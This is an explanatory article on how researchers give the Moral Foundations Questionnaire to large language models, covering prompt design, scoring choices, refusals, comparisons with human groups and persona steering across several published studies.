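# Probing large language models with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire

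## What the questionnaire asks and how to put it to a language model

According to moral foundations theory, moral judgement rests on several distinct intuitive concerns, which people and cultures weight differently. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the theory in 2004, after reviewing work in evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology. Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues built the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) to measure how much weight a person gives to each concern. Since 2022, researchers have also given it to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They want to profile the values in a model's answers, compare them with those of human groups and see how far a prompt can shift them.

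The original theory has five foundations. Care covers the suffering of others, and fairness covers rights, justice and reciprocity. Loyalty means standing by one's group, authority means deferring to legitimate leaders and traditions, and purity means avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) calls care and fairness the individualizing foundations, because they centre on protecting individuals from harm and unfair treatment. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, describing the societies that supply most participants in psychology.) Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, because they tie people into groups and institutions. In the United States, liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, while conservatives score higher on the binding foundations,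 so a set of foundation scores, or profile, can look like evidence of a political leaning.

Haidt and his colleagues always treated their list of five foundations as open to revision. They held that morality is more than one thing, and they set criteria for adding a foundation. Among other things, the concern should be common across cultures, trigger automatic emotional reactions and have a plausible evolutionary origin. The list changed in 2023, so readers need to know which version of the questionnaire a study used.

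### The original form, the MFQ-30

The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* by Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008) has 32 items, 30 of which count towards the scores. In the first part, respondents rate how relevant each of a list of considerations is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the second part, they rate their agreement with statements, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each part has 15 scored items, three per foundation.

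| Foundation | Group | Relevance items | Agreement items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Individualizing | 1, 7, 12 | 17, 23, 28 | "Whether or not someone was cruel" |
| Fairness | Individualizing | 2, 8, 13 | 18, 24, 29 | "Whether or not someone acted unfairly" |
| Loyalty | Binding | 3, 9, 14 | 19, 25, 30 | "I am proud of my country's history" |
| Authority | Binding | 4, 10, 15 | 20, 26, 31 | "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" |
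| Purity | Binding | 5, 11, 16 | 21, 27, 32 | "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" |

The two remaining items catch people who are not paying attention. Item 6 is whether someone was good at math, which an attentive respondent should rate as irrelevant to right and wrong. Item 22 is the statement that it is better to do good than to do bad. Neither is scored, but both are numbered in the key, so a researcher who deletes them, renumbers the rest and applies the published key will assign most of the items to the wrong foundation. They are also worth keeping when testing a model, because a high rating for skill at math is a simple sign that the model is not responding to the content of the items.

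There are two ways to score the questionnaire. On the 2008 form, respondents add up their six answers for each foundation, which gives a score from 0 to 30. Most studies of language models take the mean of the six answers, which gives a score from 0 to 5. The form lists the average scores of politically moderate Americans as 20.2 for care and 12.6 for purity, or about 3.4 and 2.1 on the 0-to-5 scale.

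No item is reverse-scored, so a person or model that agrees with everything by answering 5 gets the maximum score on all five foundations. The differences between a model's foundation scores are therefore more trustworthy than their overall level.

Older papers also use different labels, with "harm", "ingroup" and "sanctity" for what newer ones call "care", "loyalty" and "purity". A high "harm" score means a strong concern about harm.

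### The revised form, the MFQ-2

Atari and colleagues rebuilt the questionnaire for two reasons. The first was that its items did not measure some foundations consistently enough. Answers to items about the same foundation should rise and fall together, and a common rule of thumb requires a coefficient of at least 0.70 for this internal consistency. In their first sample, of Americans and Indians, the MFQ-30 reached only 0.66 for care and 0.64 for fairness, though it did better on loyalty, authority and purity. Samples from outside the West had often given worse results. The relevance items contributed to the problem, and some researchers had used them without the agreement items, which Atari and colleagues advise against.

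The other reason was theoretical. "Fairness" mixed equality, the wish for equal treatment and outcomes, with proportionality, the wish that people receive what their effort or merit has earned. A person can care about both or neither, so a low score on one does not imply a high score on the other.

Atari and colleagues wrote 116 candidate items and cut them to 36 over several rounds. The whole project used data from 25 populations. The MFQ-2 has six items for each of six foundations (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity). One equality item is "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income", and one proportionality item is "I think people should be rewarded in proportion to what they contribute". The questionnaire has no relevance items or catch items. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions, from 1 (does not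 describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well), and the score for each foundation is again the mean of its six items.

Scores from the two forms are therefore not interchangeable. The lowest possible score is 0 on the MFQ-30 and 1 on the MFQ-2, and a 3 means "somewhat relevant" or "slightly agree" on the MFQ-30 but "moderately describes me" on the MFQ-2. Atari and colleagues also deliberately included more items about emotional reactions in the MFQ-2, such as being pained or upset by something, because the theory treats moral judgement as fast and automatic. People can answer these items without much thought, but a model trained to point out that it has no feelings has a reason to decline.

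Some papers on language models get the six foundations wrong. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, used the MFQ-2 but listed its dimensions as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty/oppression. The MFQ-2 has no liberty scale, and it splits fairness into equality and proportionality. The items may have been correct, but a reader who wants to use such results has to check the item numbers to see which column holds equality and which holds proportionality. The same mistake occurs with the older form. The abstract of the best-known study of language models, introduced in the next part, lists liberty/oppression among the five factors, although the study measured loyalty, authority and the rest in the usual way.

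### From people to models

In 2022, Kathleen Fraser, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Esma Balkir gave the MFQ and other morality inventories to Delphi, a model trained specifically for commonsense moral judgement. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) cite that work as the closest to their own. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, they gave the MFQ to two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They published the study in 2024 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing.

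A person fills in the form once, and the researcher adds up the numbers. With a model, the researcher has to decide what text to send, how often to send it and how to turn the replies into one number per item. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) made several of these decisions differently in a later study, *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*.

| Choice | Abdulhai and colleagues | Costa and colleagues |
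|---|---|---|
| Models | Four sizes or versions of GPT-3, and PaLM | 15 models, among them Claude 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 |
| Items per call | One | One |
| Form of the answer | A label in words | A digit from 0 to 5, then reasoning |
| Example answer in the prompt | Yes, with a changing label | None |
| Temperature | 0 | 0.1 |
| Calls per item | 50 or 6 | 10 |
| Combining the answers | Majority vote | Mean |

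#### One item or the whole form

Both teams sent each item in a separate call, with the instructions repeated every time, because a model's earlier answers stay in its context and can influence later ones. A model that gives 5 to the first three items, for example, may continue the pattern. Separate calls add up quickly. Costa and colleagues tested 100 personas (short descriptions of a character for the model to play) on 30 items with 10 repeats, which took 30,000 requests per model.

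Sending the whole form at once shows the model the items together and in order, as the people whose averages researchers use for comparison saw them. It also costs much less than sending each item in a separate call. But the model then has to change scales halfway through, and if it skips a line, every later answer can be matched to the wrong item. Separate calls are the safer default for measuring how a model responds to each item.

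#### The wording of the scale

Small departures from the original questionnaire are common. On the 2008 form, people rate how relevant a consideration is to *their* thinking. Costa and colleagues kept this personal wording in their template, which has the phrase "to your thinking" followed by the consideration and the six labelled points of the scale. Abdulhai and colleagues instead told the model to label how relevant the sentence is "in determining what is right and wrong". This is more impersonal, and a model could reasonably treat it as a request for what people in general consider relevant. Both prompts also omit the form's explanations of the ends of the relevance scale, such as that 0 means the consideration has nothing to do with one's judgements.

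We can't tell from these two studies how much such changes matter, because the studies also differ in their models and almost everything else. A researcher who wants to compare a model with people should stay as close to the original wording as possible and publish the full prompt.

#### An example answer

GPT-3 was less reliable than current models at following instructions, and a demonstration helped it reply in the right format. Abdulhai and colleagues put a dummy example before each item, the sentence "The sky is blue" with a label such as "very relevant". The sentence has no moral content, so it gives no hint about which foundation to favour. Because a model may copy the label, the team rotated it through all six points of the scale.

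This spread the label's influence evenly but did not remove it. DaVinci3, a version of GPT-3, answered on a scale from 0 to 5, and the standard deviation of its answers was zero on five of the first ten questions but above 1 on three others. Since the team ran the models with randomness turned off, the changing label is the most likely source of that variation. Even with the example, the smallest GPT-3 engine, Ada, often gave replies unrelated to the question, so the team left it out.

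Costa and colleagues gave no example. They told the model to start its response with an integer from 0 to 5 and to continue with its reasoning. A program can easily read a leading digit, and researchers can inspect the reasoning. Because the rating comes first, the written reasoning justifies it after the fact and cannot influence it, as it could if the order were reversed. Giving the rating first is arguably closer to the quick intuitions that the theory is about. However, many recent models produce hidden reasoning before any visible reply, and for them the instruction fixes only the order of what the user sees.

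#### Temperature

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the temperature setting controls how it picks among them. At 0 it takes the most probable token nearly every time. At 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Low settings make results easier to reproduce, but they hide how close the other answers were in probability.

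A low sampling temperature can make a near-tie between two ratings look like a firm view. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model would answer 4 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4, for a mean rating of 3.6. At temperature 0.1, the ratio between the two probabilities rises from 1.5 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the same model answers 4 about 98% of the time and its mean rating is 3.98.

Münker left the temperature at each model's default, reasoning that an ordinary user would do the same. That is fair for a study of ordinary use, but defaults differ between models, so some of the difference in spread between two models may come from the temperature. Any study should report the temperature it used.

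#### Repeats

The useful number of repeats depends on the temperature. At the default settings, 50 runs such as Münker's show how much a model's answers vary. At temperature 0, the same prompt returns almost the same answer each time, so 50 runs give little more information than one.

Abdulhai and colleagues describe their procedure inconsistently in the 2023 version of their study. In the body of the paper, they ask each question 50 times, with a randomly chosen label in the dummy example. In the appendix, they average six responses per question, one for each label, but a few lines later they give majority vote as the rule. The first two descriptions differ less than they seem to, because 50 calls at temperature 0 with only six possible labels amount to about six distinct trials, some counted more often than others. Anyone repeating the study should check the procedure against the published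 code and the EMNLP version. A new study should report both the number of calls and the number of different prompts, which is the more useful figure.

#### Majority vote or mean

When a model answers the same item several times, researchers have to combine the answers into one number. Costa and colleagues took the mean. Abdulhai and colleagues took the most frequent answer, because a mean can be a value, such as 4.04, that a person could not choose on the form.

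If a model answered an item 50 times and gave 26 fives and 24 threes, the majority vote would be 5 and the mean 4.04. If two of the fives were threes instead, the majority vote would fall to 3, but the mean would fall only to 3.96. This item alone would then lower the foundation score by a third of a point under majority vote and by about 0.01 under the mean.

The mean is the better default. It can produce a value that isn't a possible answer, but this matters little because the foundation score is already an average over six items, and the human scores it is compared with are averages over many people. The mean can also mislead, since 4.04 suggests that the model tends to answer 4, and this model never did. Publishing the distribution of answers for each item solves both problems with little extra work.

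#### Sampled answers or token probabilities

If the rating is the first thing in the reply, there is a way to do without repeats. Some providers return the probabilities of the next token, so a researcher can read off how likely each of the six digits was. Costa and colleagues did this for five OpenAI models. The calculation starts from the raw score $s_k$ that the model gives to each digit $k$. Dividing that score by the temperature $T$ and taking the exponential gives the digit a weight, $w_k = e^{s_k/T}$, and the probability of a rating is its share of the total weight:

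$$P(k) = \frac{w_k}{w_0 + w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4 + w_5}$$

The expected rating is the sum of $k \times P(k)$ over the six digits. One call per item is enough to calculate the whole distribution at any temperature. To check the calculation, Costa and colleagues sampled the smallest models 50 times per question at three higher temperatures, and the results agreed well with it.

OpenAI returns probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens, and sometimes a digit is not among them. Costa and colleagues gave a missing digit the lowest probability on the list, which is the highest it could have had. When they gave it a probability of almost zero instead, their summary measures hardly changed.

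The less visible limit comes from the formula, which divides by the total probability of the six digits alone. If a model would begin its reply with "As" 97% of the time, on the way to "As an AI, I have no country", and puts 2% on the digit 4 and 1% on the digit 3, the formula discards the 97% and returns a rating of 3.67. Costa and colleagues count the near-elimination of failures to read a rating as an advantage of the method, and for their purposes it is one. But for a model that mostly declines to answer, the rating describes a reply that a user would rarely see. Reporting the total probability on the six digits next to the rating would expose such cases.

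#### Refusals

Just as a person may skip a question, a model may fail to give a clear rating. It may decline, discuss the issue in general terms or put the rating in the middle of a paragraph. Costa and colleagues first accepted only replies that opened with a digit. They recorded each failure and tried again, then if necessary accepted replies that gave the rating later. Most failures opened with words such as "As a …" and gave a rating later, so they were formatting errors more than refusals, though a few real refusals remained.

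The number of failed rows varied widely by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 1,924, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 344 and GPT-4.1 had 4. Most failures were specific to particular combinations of model and question. Two personas, a researcher who studies moose and a developer of language courses, led to failures in several models, and nothing in their descriptions explains why.

If a model still gave no valid rating for an item under some persona, the team removed that persona from that model's analysis, because their measure of how much personas shift the answers needs a complete table. As a result, the analysis does not use the same set of personas for all 15 models.

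In a simple profile, a single refusal can raise or lower a foundation's score depending on how the researcher treats missing answers, a rule many readers would not think to check. Suppose, in another invented example, that a model rates the six care items 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 1, for a mean of 4.0. If it refuses the last item and the researcher averages the other five, the care score rises to 4.6. If the researcher instead adds up the answers as on the 2008 form, the blank counts as 0 and the total is 23 out of 30, or 3.8 on the scale from 0 to 5.

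Refusals are also unlikely to be spread randomly across items. A cautious developer might train a model to avoid items about God, chastity or the roles of men and women, all of which belong to the binding foundations. So a study should report the number of refusals for each item, and if it compares several models, it should also recalculate the scores using only the items that every model answered. If this changes the order of the models, refusals account for part of the original result.

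## Comparing a model's scores with people's and reading a political leaning

Researchers have to compare a model's scores with people's to infer a political leaning from its profile. High scores on care and fairness alone don't indicate a leaning, because people across the political spectrum consider both important. Researchers usually measure either how far the model's profile is from a human group's average profile, or how much higher the model scores on the individualizing foundations than on the binding ones.

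### Distance and gap

To calculate the distance, a researcher takes the difference between the model and the human group on each foundation, drops the minus signs and adds up the results. If $m_f$ is the model's score on foundation $f$ and $h_f$ is the group's average, then

$$D = \sum_f |m_f - h_f|$$

The gap is the mean of the two individualizing scores minus the mean of the three binding scores:

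$$G = \frac{m_{care} + m_{fairness}}{2} - \frac{m_{loyalty} + m_{authority} + m_{purity}}{3}$$

The distance and the gap can lead to different conclusions. If a model rates every item one point higher than a human group does, its distance from that group is 5, but its gap is the same as the group's. The distance also doesn't show the direction of a difference, so two models can be equally far from the average conservative when one scores lower on loyalty and the other scores higher.

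Knowing how much people differ from each other also helps in interpreting a model's distance from a group. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) compared six models with 1,282 Norwegians. Converted to the 0-to-5 scale, the standard deviation of the Norwegians' scores is between 0.63 and 0.83 on each foundation. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a typical respondent is about 2.9 away from the sample average. A model at a distance of 2 from a group's average may therefore be closer to it than most of the group's members are.

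Andersen and Dichas used a measure that takes this variation into account, the squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$d^2 = (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's five scores, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the human averages, and $\Sigma$ describes how much people vary on each foundation and which foundations vary together. Norwegians who score high on care tend to score high on fairness too, so high scores on both are less unusual for a model than a high care score with a low fairness score. With five foundations, the respondents' mean $d^2$ is about 5. Gemma 4, a small open-weight model from Google, had a $d^2$ of 3.65, and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B had 6.26.

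### GPT-3 and PaLM

Abdulhai and colleagues used the simple distance. They compared four GPT-3 engines and PaLM with 1,613 anonymous online participants, 7,226 American college students and 478 Korean college students, and split each sample by how participants described their politics. They gave the models no political prompt. Each cell below gives the distance from liberals, moderates and conservatives, in that order.

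| Model | Online participants | American students | Korean students |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci3 | 4.03 / 3.42 / 2.77 | 3.87 / 2.62 / 2.90 | 1.83 / 1.82 / 2.07 |
| DaVinci2 | 4.03 / 1.48 / 1.23 | 4.83 / 2.98 / 2.57 | 3.53 / 2.88 / 2.57 |
| Curie | 6.10 / 5.15 / 4.77 | 6.53 / 3.75 / 4.10 | 4.70 / 4.05 / 3.50 |
| Babbage | 6.87 / 4.32 / 3.23 | 7.37 / 4.52 / 2.60 | 5.07 / 3.92 / 3.30 |
| PaLM | 3.88 / 2.75 / 2.77 | 4.38 / 1.53 / 2.10 | 2.08 / 0.93 / 0.90 |

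Abdulhai and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly closest to conservatives. DaVinci2, for example, was at a distance of 1.230 from the online conservatives and 4.033 from the online liberals. The researchers suggested that the training data might have a slight conservative bias.

The table is better evidence that the models are not liberal than that they are conservative. Liberals are not the nearest group in any of the 15 comparisons, but moderates are nearest in five, and some margins are tiny. For example, PaLM was 0.900 from Korean conservatives and 0.933 from Korean moderates. Changing the majority answer to one item by one point moves a foundation score by a sixth of a point (0.167), so if PaLM's score on that foundation lies between the two groups' averages, one different answer could change which group is nearer. PaLM was also closer to Korean conservatives than to any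 American group. Few people would call it Korean on that basis, and the same caution applies to calling it conservative.

The online sample is a poor match for the test the models took. It comes from the first study in Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*. The participants, fewer than half of them American, rated only 15 relevance items, three per foundation, and the three authority items had an internal consistency of just 0.39. The models' scores also include the agreement statements, which can be more strongly related to politics. In the paper's second study, on Americans, the standardized coefficient linking conservatism to loyalty was 0.11 for the relevance items and 0.67 for the agreement items.

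### Why an even profile can look conservative

Graham and colleagues found that conservatives weight the five foundations more evenly than liberals do. A model that gives nearly the same answer to every question also has an even profile, for reasons that may have nothing to do with politics.

Consider a model that answers 3 to every item. No study here reports its distance from people, but the averages that Andersen and Dichas give for Norwegians make the calculation easy. On the 0-to-5 scale they are 3.45 for care, 3.50 for fairness, 2.60 for loyalty, 2.67 for authority and 2.33 for purity, so the distance is

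$$0.45 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.33 + 0.67 = 2.35$$

This is less than a typical Norwegian's 2.9. It is also close to the result for Gemma 4, which answered the catch items sensibly and is 2.10 from the Norwegian average on care and fairness alone.

Andersen and Dichas do not split the Norwegians by politics, and Graham and colleagues plot the averages of their political groups without listing them, so the averages in this example are invented. Suppose that liberals average 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1.5 on the five foundations, and conservatives average 3.2, 3.2, 3, 3 and 2.8. The model that always answers 3 differs from the liberal averages by a total of 5.5 and from the conservative averages by 0.6. But a model that always answers 2 differs from the liberal averages by 4.5 and from the conservative averages by 5.2, so it would be classed as liberal. Both models have a gap of 0 because they give the same answer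 to every question, whatever it asks about.

Three of the six models that Andersen and Dichas tested gave flat or middling answers that looked close to human on average, but they failed a check based on the two catch items. To pass, a respondent had to rate the math item in the lower half of the scale and the item about doing good in the upper half. Among the Norwegians, 92.2% passed.

Abdulhai and colleagues report no such check, so some of their smaller engines may have had the same problem. DaVinci2 scored highest on care and fairness and lowest on authority, but its scores varied less across the foundations than human liberals' scores did, which put it close to the conservatives. These scores are good evidence that its profile was fairly even, but weak evidence that it had conservative opinions.

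### Fifteen newer models

Costa and colleagues' default profiles look quite different. With no persona, their 15 models average 4.11 for care, 4.41 for fairness, 2.53 for loyalty, 2.55 for authority and 1.95 for purity. The gaps below come from each model's scores.

| Model | Individualizing mean | Binding mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.40 | 1.33 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 4.42 | 1.66 | 2.8 |
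| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.61 | 2.09 | 2.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 4.45 | 1.98 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.66 | 2.25 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.35 | 2.15 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.66 | 2.56 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4 | 4.15 | 2.12 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.65 | 2.90 | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.20 | 2.45 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.87 | 3.16 | 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.67 | 2.00 | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.48 | 2.86 | 1.6 |
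| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3.90 | 3.43 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.50 | 2.17 | 0.3 |

The average gap is about 1.9, compared with 0.9 among the Norwegians. On the 2008 form, the 15 models also show a wider gap than politically moderate Americans, scoring 2.2 points higher on care than on purity, compared with about 1.3 for the Americans.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is best left out until someone has checked its answers. Its scores are 2.00 ± 0.00 for care, loyalty and authority, 3.00 ± 1.00 for fairness and 2.50 ± 0.50 for purity. Costa and colleagues attribute the errors to variation between repeated runs, but for most models they are far too large for that at a temperature of 0.1. They better fit the spread among a foundation's items. If only two fairness items had valid answers, a 2 and a 4, the result would be 3.00 ± 1.00. Missing answers are therefore a plausible explanation, but six valid answers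 could also produce these figures, and Costa and colleagues don't mention missing answers in this part of the data. Without this model, the average gap rises to about 2.0.

Gemma 4 is the newest model in any of these comparisons. In Norwegian, its gap is about 1.8 on the 0-to-5 scale, roughly twice the Norwegians' gap. Qwen3-14B also scored above the Norwegians on care and fairness, but its purity score was as high as their care score. The studies do not cover the large commercial models released in 2026.

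A wide gap resembles the pattern among American liberals, but it does not by itself establish a liberal leaning. Graham and colleagues warn that the distinction between individualizing and binding concerns does not match left and right everywhere. Socialist movements have often put the group above the individual, and libertarians on the right prize individual liberty. Blumenau and Lauderdale argue in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations* that differences in how people rate abstract principles do not show that liberals and conservatives have fundamentally different moral intuitions. It is safer to say only that a model with a wide gap answers this questionnaire more as American liberals do.

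### Did the models change, or the method?

The two studies' results are less opposed than they seem. DaVinci2, like the newer models, scored higher on care and fairness than on the other foundations. Abdulhai and colleagues called it conservative based on the distance between its scores and those of human groups, while Costa and colleagues did not compare their models with people. The studies also used different prompts and rules for combining answers.

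There is some evidence of a real change. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same test to DaVinci2 and to DaVinci3, which they believed had been trained on human feedback. DaVinci2 was closer to conservatives than to liberals by 2.80 in the online sample, 2.27 in the American sample and 0.97 in the Korean one. DaVinci3 was closer to conservatives by only 1.26 and 0.97 in the first two samples, and was slightly closer to liberals in the Korean one. This fits the idea that post-training moves models away from a conservative-looking profile, though the two models may have differed in other ways. To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to give old and new models the same prompts and compare them with the same people.

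In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) found a similar tilt with a different test. He gave 21 models the 116 Moral Foundations Vignettes, short scenes such as a student copying answers in an exam, and asked how wrong each act was on a scale from 0 to 4. He then subtracted the average rating of a US sample from each model's rating and averaged the differences for each foundation, keeping the minus signs. The results show whether a model judged the acts more or less harshly than the US sample did, and by how much.

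On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less harshly. The largest difference was on loyalty, especially for OpenAI's models. Kirgis suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty, which developers train for directly. In one of the loyalty vignettes, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year, and a model trained to favor openness might rate that as only slightly wrong.

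Kirgis also found that each developer's larger and more capable models tended to score further from the US sample. Abdulhai and colleagues found the opposite among the GPT-3 engines, where DaVinci2's scores were much closer to people's than those of the smaller Babbage and Curie. Both can be true if the smallest early engines differed from people because they handled the questions badly, while later models differ because of consistent preferences.

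The evidence on model size is still limited. Kirgis shows the trend on a plot that reduces the ratings to two dimensions, without a table of distances, and his larger models are often also newer. In Costa and colleagues' data, the gap grows from 0.5 for GPT-4.1 Nano to 2.5 for Mini and 3.1 for the full model, but Gemini 2.5 Flash has a smaller gap than its Lite version.

### Other languages and countries

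The MFQ-2 splits fairness into equality and proportionality, and a model can score differently on the two. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages, 100 times per language. In English, GPT-4o-mini averaged 4.90 for care, 4.18 for proportionality and 2.79 for equality. Equality was its lowest score in all eight languages. A model with a high fairness score on the older form can therefore still show low support for equal incomes, a cause usually associated with the left.

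The gap also depends on how a researcher handles fairness, which the MFQ-2 splits into equality and proportionality. For GPT-4o-mini in English, the gap is about 0.2 with care and equality, and about 0.85 with care and proportionality. On the MFQ-30, the same model had a gap of 1.7. The scales and prompts differ, but a political label that depends this much on the version of the questionnaire is unreliable.

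A model's scores also depend on the language of the test. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 4.40 for loyalty in Russian and 2.46 in Spanish, a difference of almost half the scale. Aksoy grouped Russian, Spanish, English and French as Western languages and compared them with Arabic, Chinese, Farsi and Japanese. The two groups' averages for loyalty differed by only 0.57, so the grouping hides most of the variation. Aksoy also reports higher purity scores in Western languages for all four models, but the scores by language show the reverse for GPT-4o-mini. Its two averages seem to have been swapped in the comparison.

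Aksoy also compared the models with 100 people in each of six languages. Across all six languages, GPT-4o-mini did not differ significantly from people on loyalty or authority. An average across languages can look accurate when a model scores too high in one and too low in another, and in Japanese GPT-4o-mini's scores were often far from the human scores. Researchers who claim that a model matches a population should report the signed difference for each language.

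Münker used one short prompt and varied the country, asking six open-weight models to answer as people from 19 countries. He concluded that the models flatten moral differences between cultures. His tests support this much better for some models than for others. With Mistral 7B, the country made no significant difference on 34 of the 36 items. It made a significant difference on 34 items with Qwen 2.5 7B, 33 with the largest Qwen model and 32 with the largest Mistral model. A significant difference shows only that a model's answers changed with the country, and they may have moved further from the answers people there give.

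Münker's distances from the human averages are harder to use. Münker calls them mean absolute differences, but several are above 4, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. Until the calculation is clear, they can at most rank the models within his study and can't be reliably compared with distances from other work. On average across the countries, Qwen 2.5 7B was closest to people at 0.817, ahead of its 72B version at 1.143, while the larger Mistral model was much closer than the smaller one. Japan was the worst match, with an average of 2.970.

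## How persona and political prompts change the scores

In a persona prompt, researchers ask a model to answer as a described person or as someone with a stated political view. Political views are the easiest to check because researchers already have average scores for people who call themselves liberal, moderate or conservative. If a model can represent these groups, each label should move its scores towards the average for people who use that label.

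### Political labels and biographies

Abdulhai and colleagues put a sentence such as "You are politically liberal" before the questionnaire and scored DaVinci2 again. Each cell in the table below gives DaVinci2's distance from human liberals, moderates and conservatives, in that order.

| Prompt | Online participants | American students | Korean students |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 / 1.48 / 1.23 | 4.83 / 2.98 / 2.57 | 3.53 / 2.88 / 2.57 |
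| Liberal | 2.53 / 1.92 / 2.64 | 2.60 / 2.42 / 4.07 | 1.63 / 2.12 / 2.67 |
| Moderate | 3.37 / 1.48 / 1.77 | 4.33 / 1.88 / 2.23 | 2.53 / 1.58 / 1.03 |
| Conservative | 6.03 / 3.48 / 2.44 | 6.67 / 4.22 / 2.90 | 4.87 / 3.92 / 2.97 |

The liberal prompt moved the model closer to liberals in the online sample, where the distance fell from 4.033 to 2.533, and in both student samples. But the model was still closest to moderates in two of the three samples. The conservative prompt increased the distance from online conservatives from 1.230 to 2.437. In all three samples, even the moderate prompt matched conservatives better than the conservative prompt did.

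Abdulhai and colleagues noticed that the conservative prompt lowered DaVinci2's fairness score, whereas human conservatives rate fairness highly. They suggested that the model had learned a caricature of conservatism from its training data and exaggerated the difference between conservatives and liberals.

Part of the result also has a simpler explanation, which is that DaVinci2 was only 1.23 from the online conservatives without a prompt. Any change adding up to more than 2.46 across the five foundations would have left it further away, whatever the direction. The model moved away from liberals, as the prompt required, so it probably went too far. But this is one old model, and the other GPT-3 engines and PaLM adapted less well to political prompts.

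In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and the open model Wizard-Vicuna. They used agreement statements from Graham, Haidt and Nosek's 2009 paper, not the full MFQ-30, and compared the models' pooled answers with human data from the same paper. Some prompts named a political ideology. Others gave the model one of 28 short biographies, such as that of a conservative 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in small-town Iowa. The team built the biographies from survey data on the traits most typical of American liberals and conservatives. It is unclear from the paper whether the biography prompts also named the ideology.

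The table below shows how many points, on a six-point scale, the models scored above or below people with the same politics. It corrects five signs that conflict with the paper's other figures.

| Foundation | Liberal label | Liberal biography | Conservative label | Conservative biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.22 | +0.29 | +0.80 | +0.56 |
| Fairness | +0.09 | −0.07 | +0.63 | +0.29 |
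| Loyalty | +0.20 | −0.16 | +0.80 | +1.13 |
| Authority | −0.29 | −0.54 | +0.44 | +1.38 |
| Purity | +0.03 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +1.38 |

The results for the conservative label don't support the idea that models caricature conservatives. These models scored higher than human conservatives on every foundation, including fairness, where DaVinci2 had scored too low. They also agreed with the statements more than people did when they had no political prompt, so the gap between individualizing and binding scores is a better guide than the scores themselves. Under the conservative label, that gap was 0.14 points wider than among human conservatives, so the models were slightly less typical of conservatives.

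The biographies did produce something like a caricature. With a conservative biography, the models scored more than a point higher than human conservatives on each of the three binding foundations, which made the gap 0.88 points narrower than among those humans. Liberal biographies produced a smaller exaggeration in the other direction, making the gap 0.40 points wider than among human liberals.

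Some of this apparent exaggeration may be accurate. A churchgoing, rural 61-year-old could well score higher on purity than the average conservative, and the study has no scores from people who match the biographies. A fair test would compare the scores for each biography with those of real respondents of the same age, religion and background.

Models also adapt to political labels when they write freely. In *Moral Mimicry*, Simmons (2023) gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT models a liberal or conservative identity and asked them to judge an action and argue for the verdict. The arguments drew more on the foundations associated with the assigned identity. This makes it less likely that the questionnaire's format alone causes the shifts in scores, but it does not show whether the arguments resemble those of real liberals and conservatives.

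### Steering towards Norwegians

Andersen and Dichas tried to move models' scores towards a national average. They first checked that prompts could shift the scores, using one persona who puts individuals first and another who puts the community first. Switching between the two changed the scores on each group of foundations by an average of 2.7 points on the 0-to-5 scale for Gemma 4, 1.8 for Qwen3-14B and 1.7 for Qwen3-8B. The scores of two of the three models that had failed the catch items hardly changed.

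The main test used a persona of an adult Norwegian who lives in a Nordic welfare society and is answering a survey. The persona reduced the squared Mahalanobis distance from the Norwegian average from 3.65 to 2.05 for Gemma 4, from 6.26 to 2.37 for Qwen3-14B and from 11.59 to 2.69 for Qwen3-8B. These reductions of 44%, 62% and 77% in the squared distance correspond to reductions of about 25%, 38% and 52% in the distance itself.

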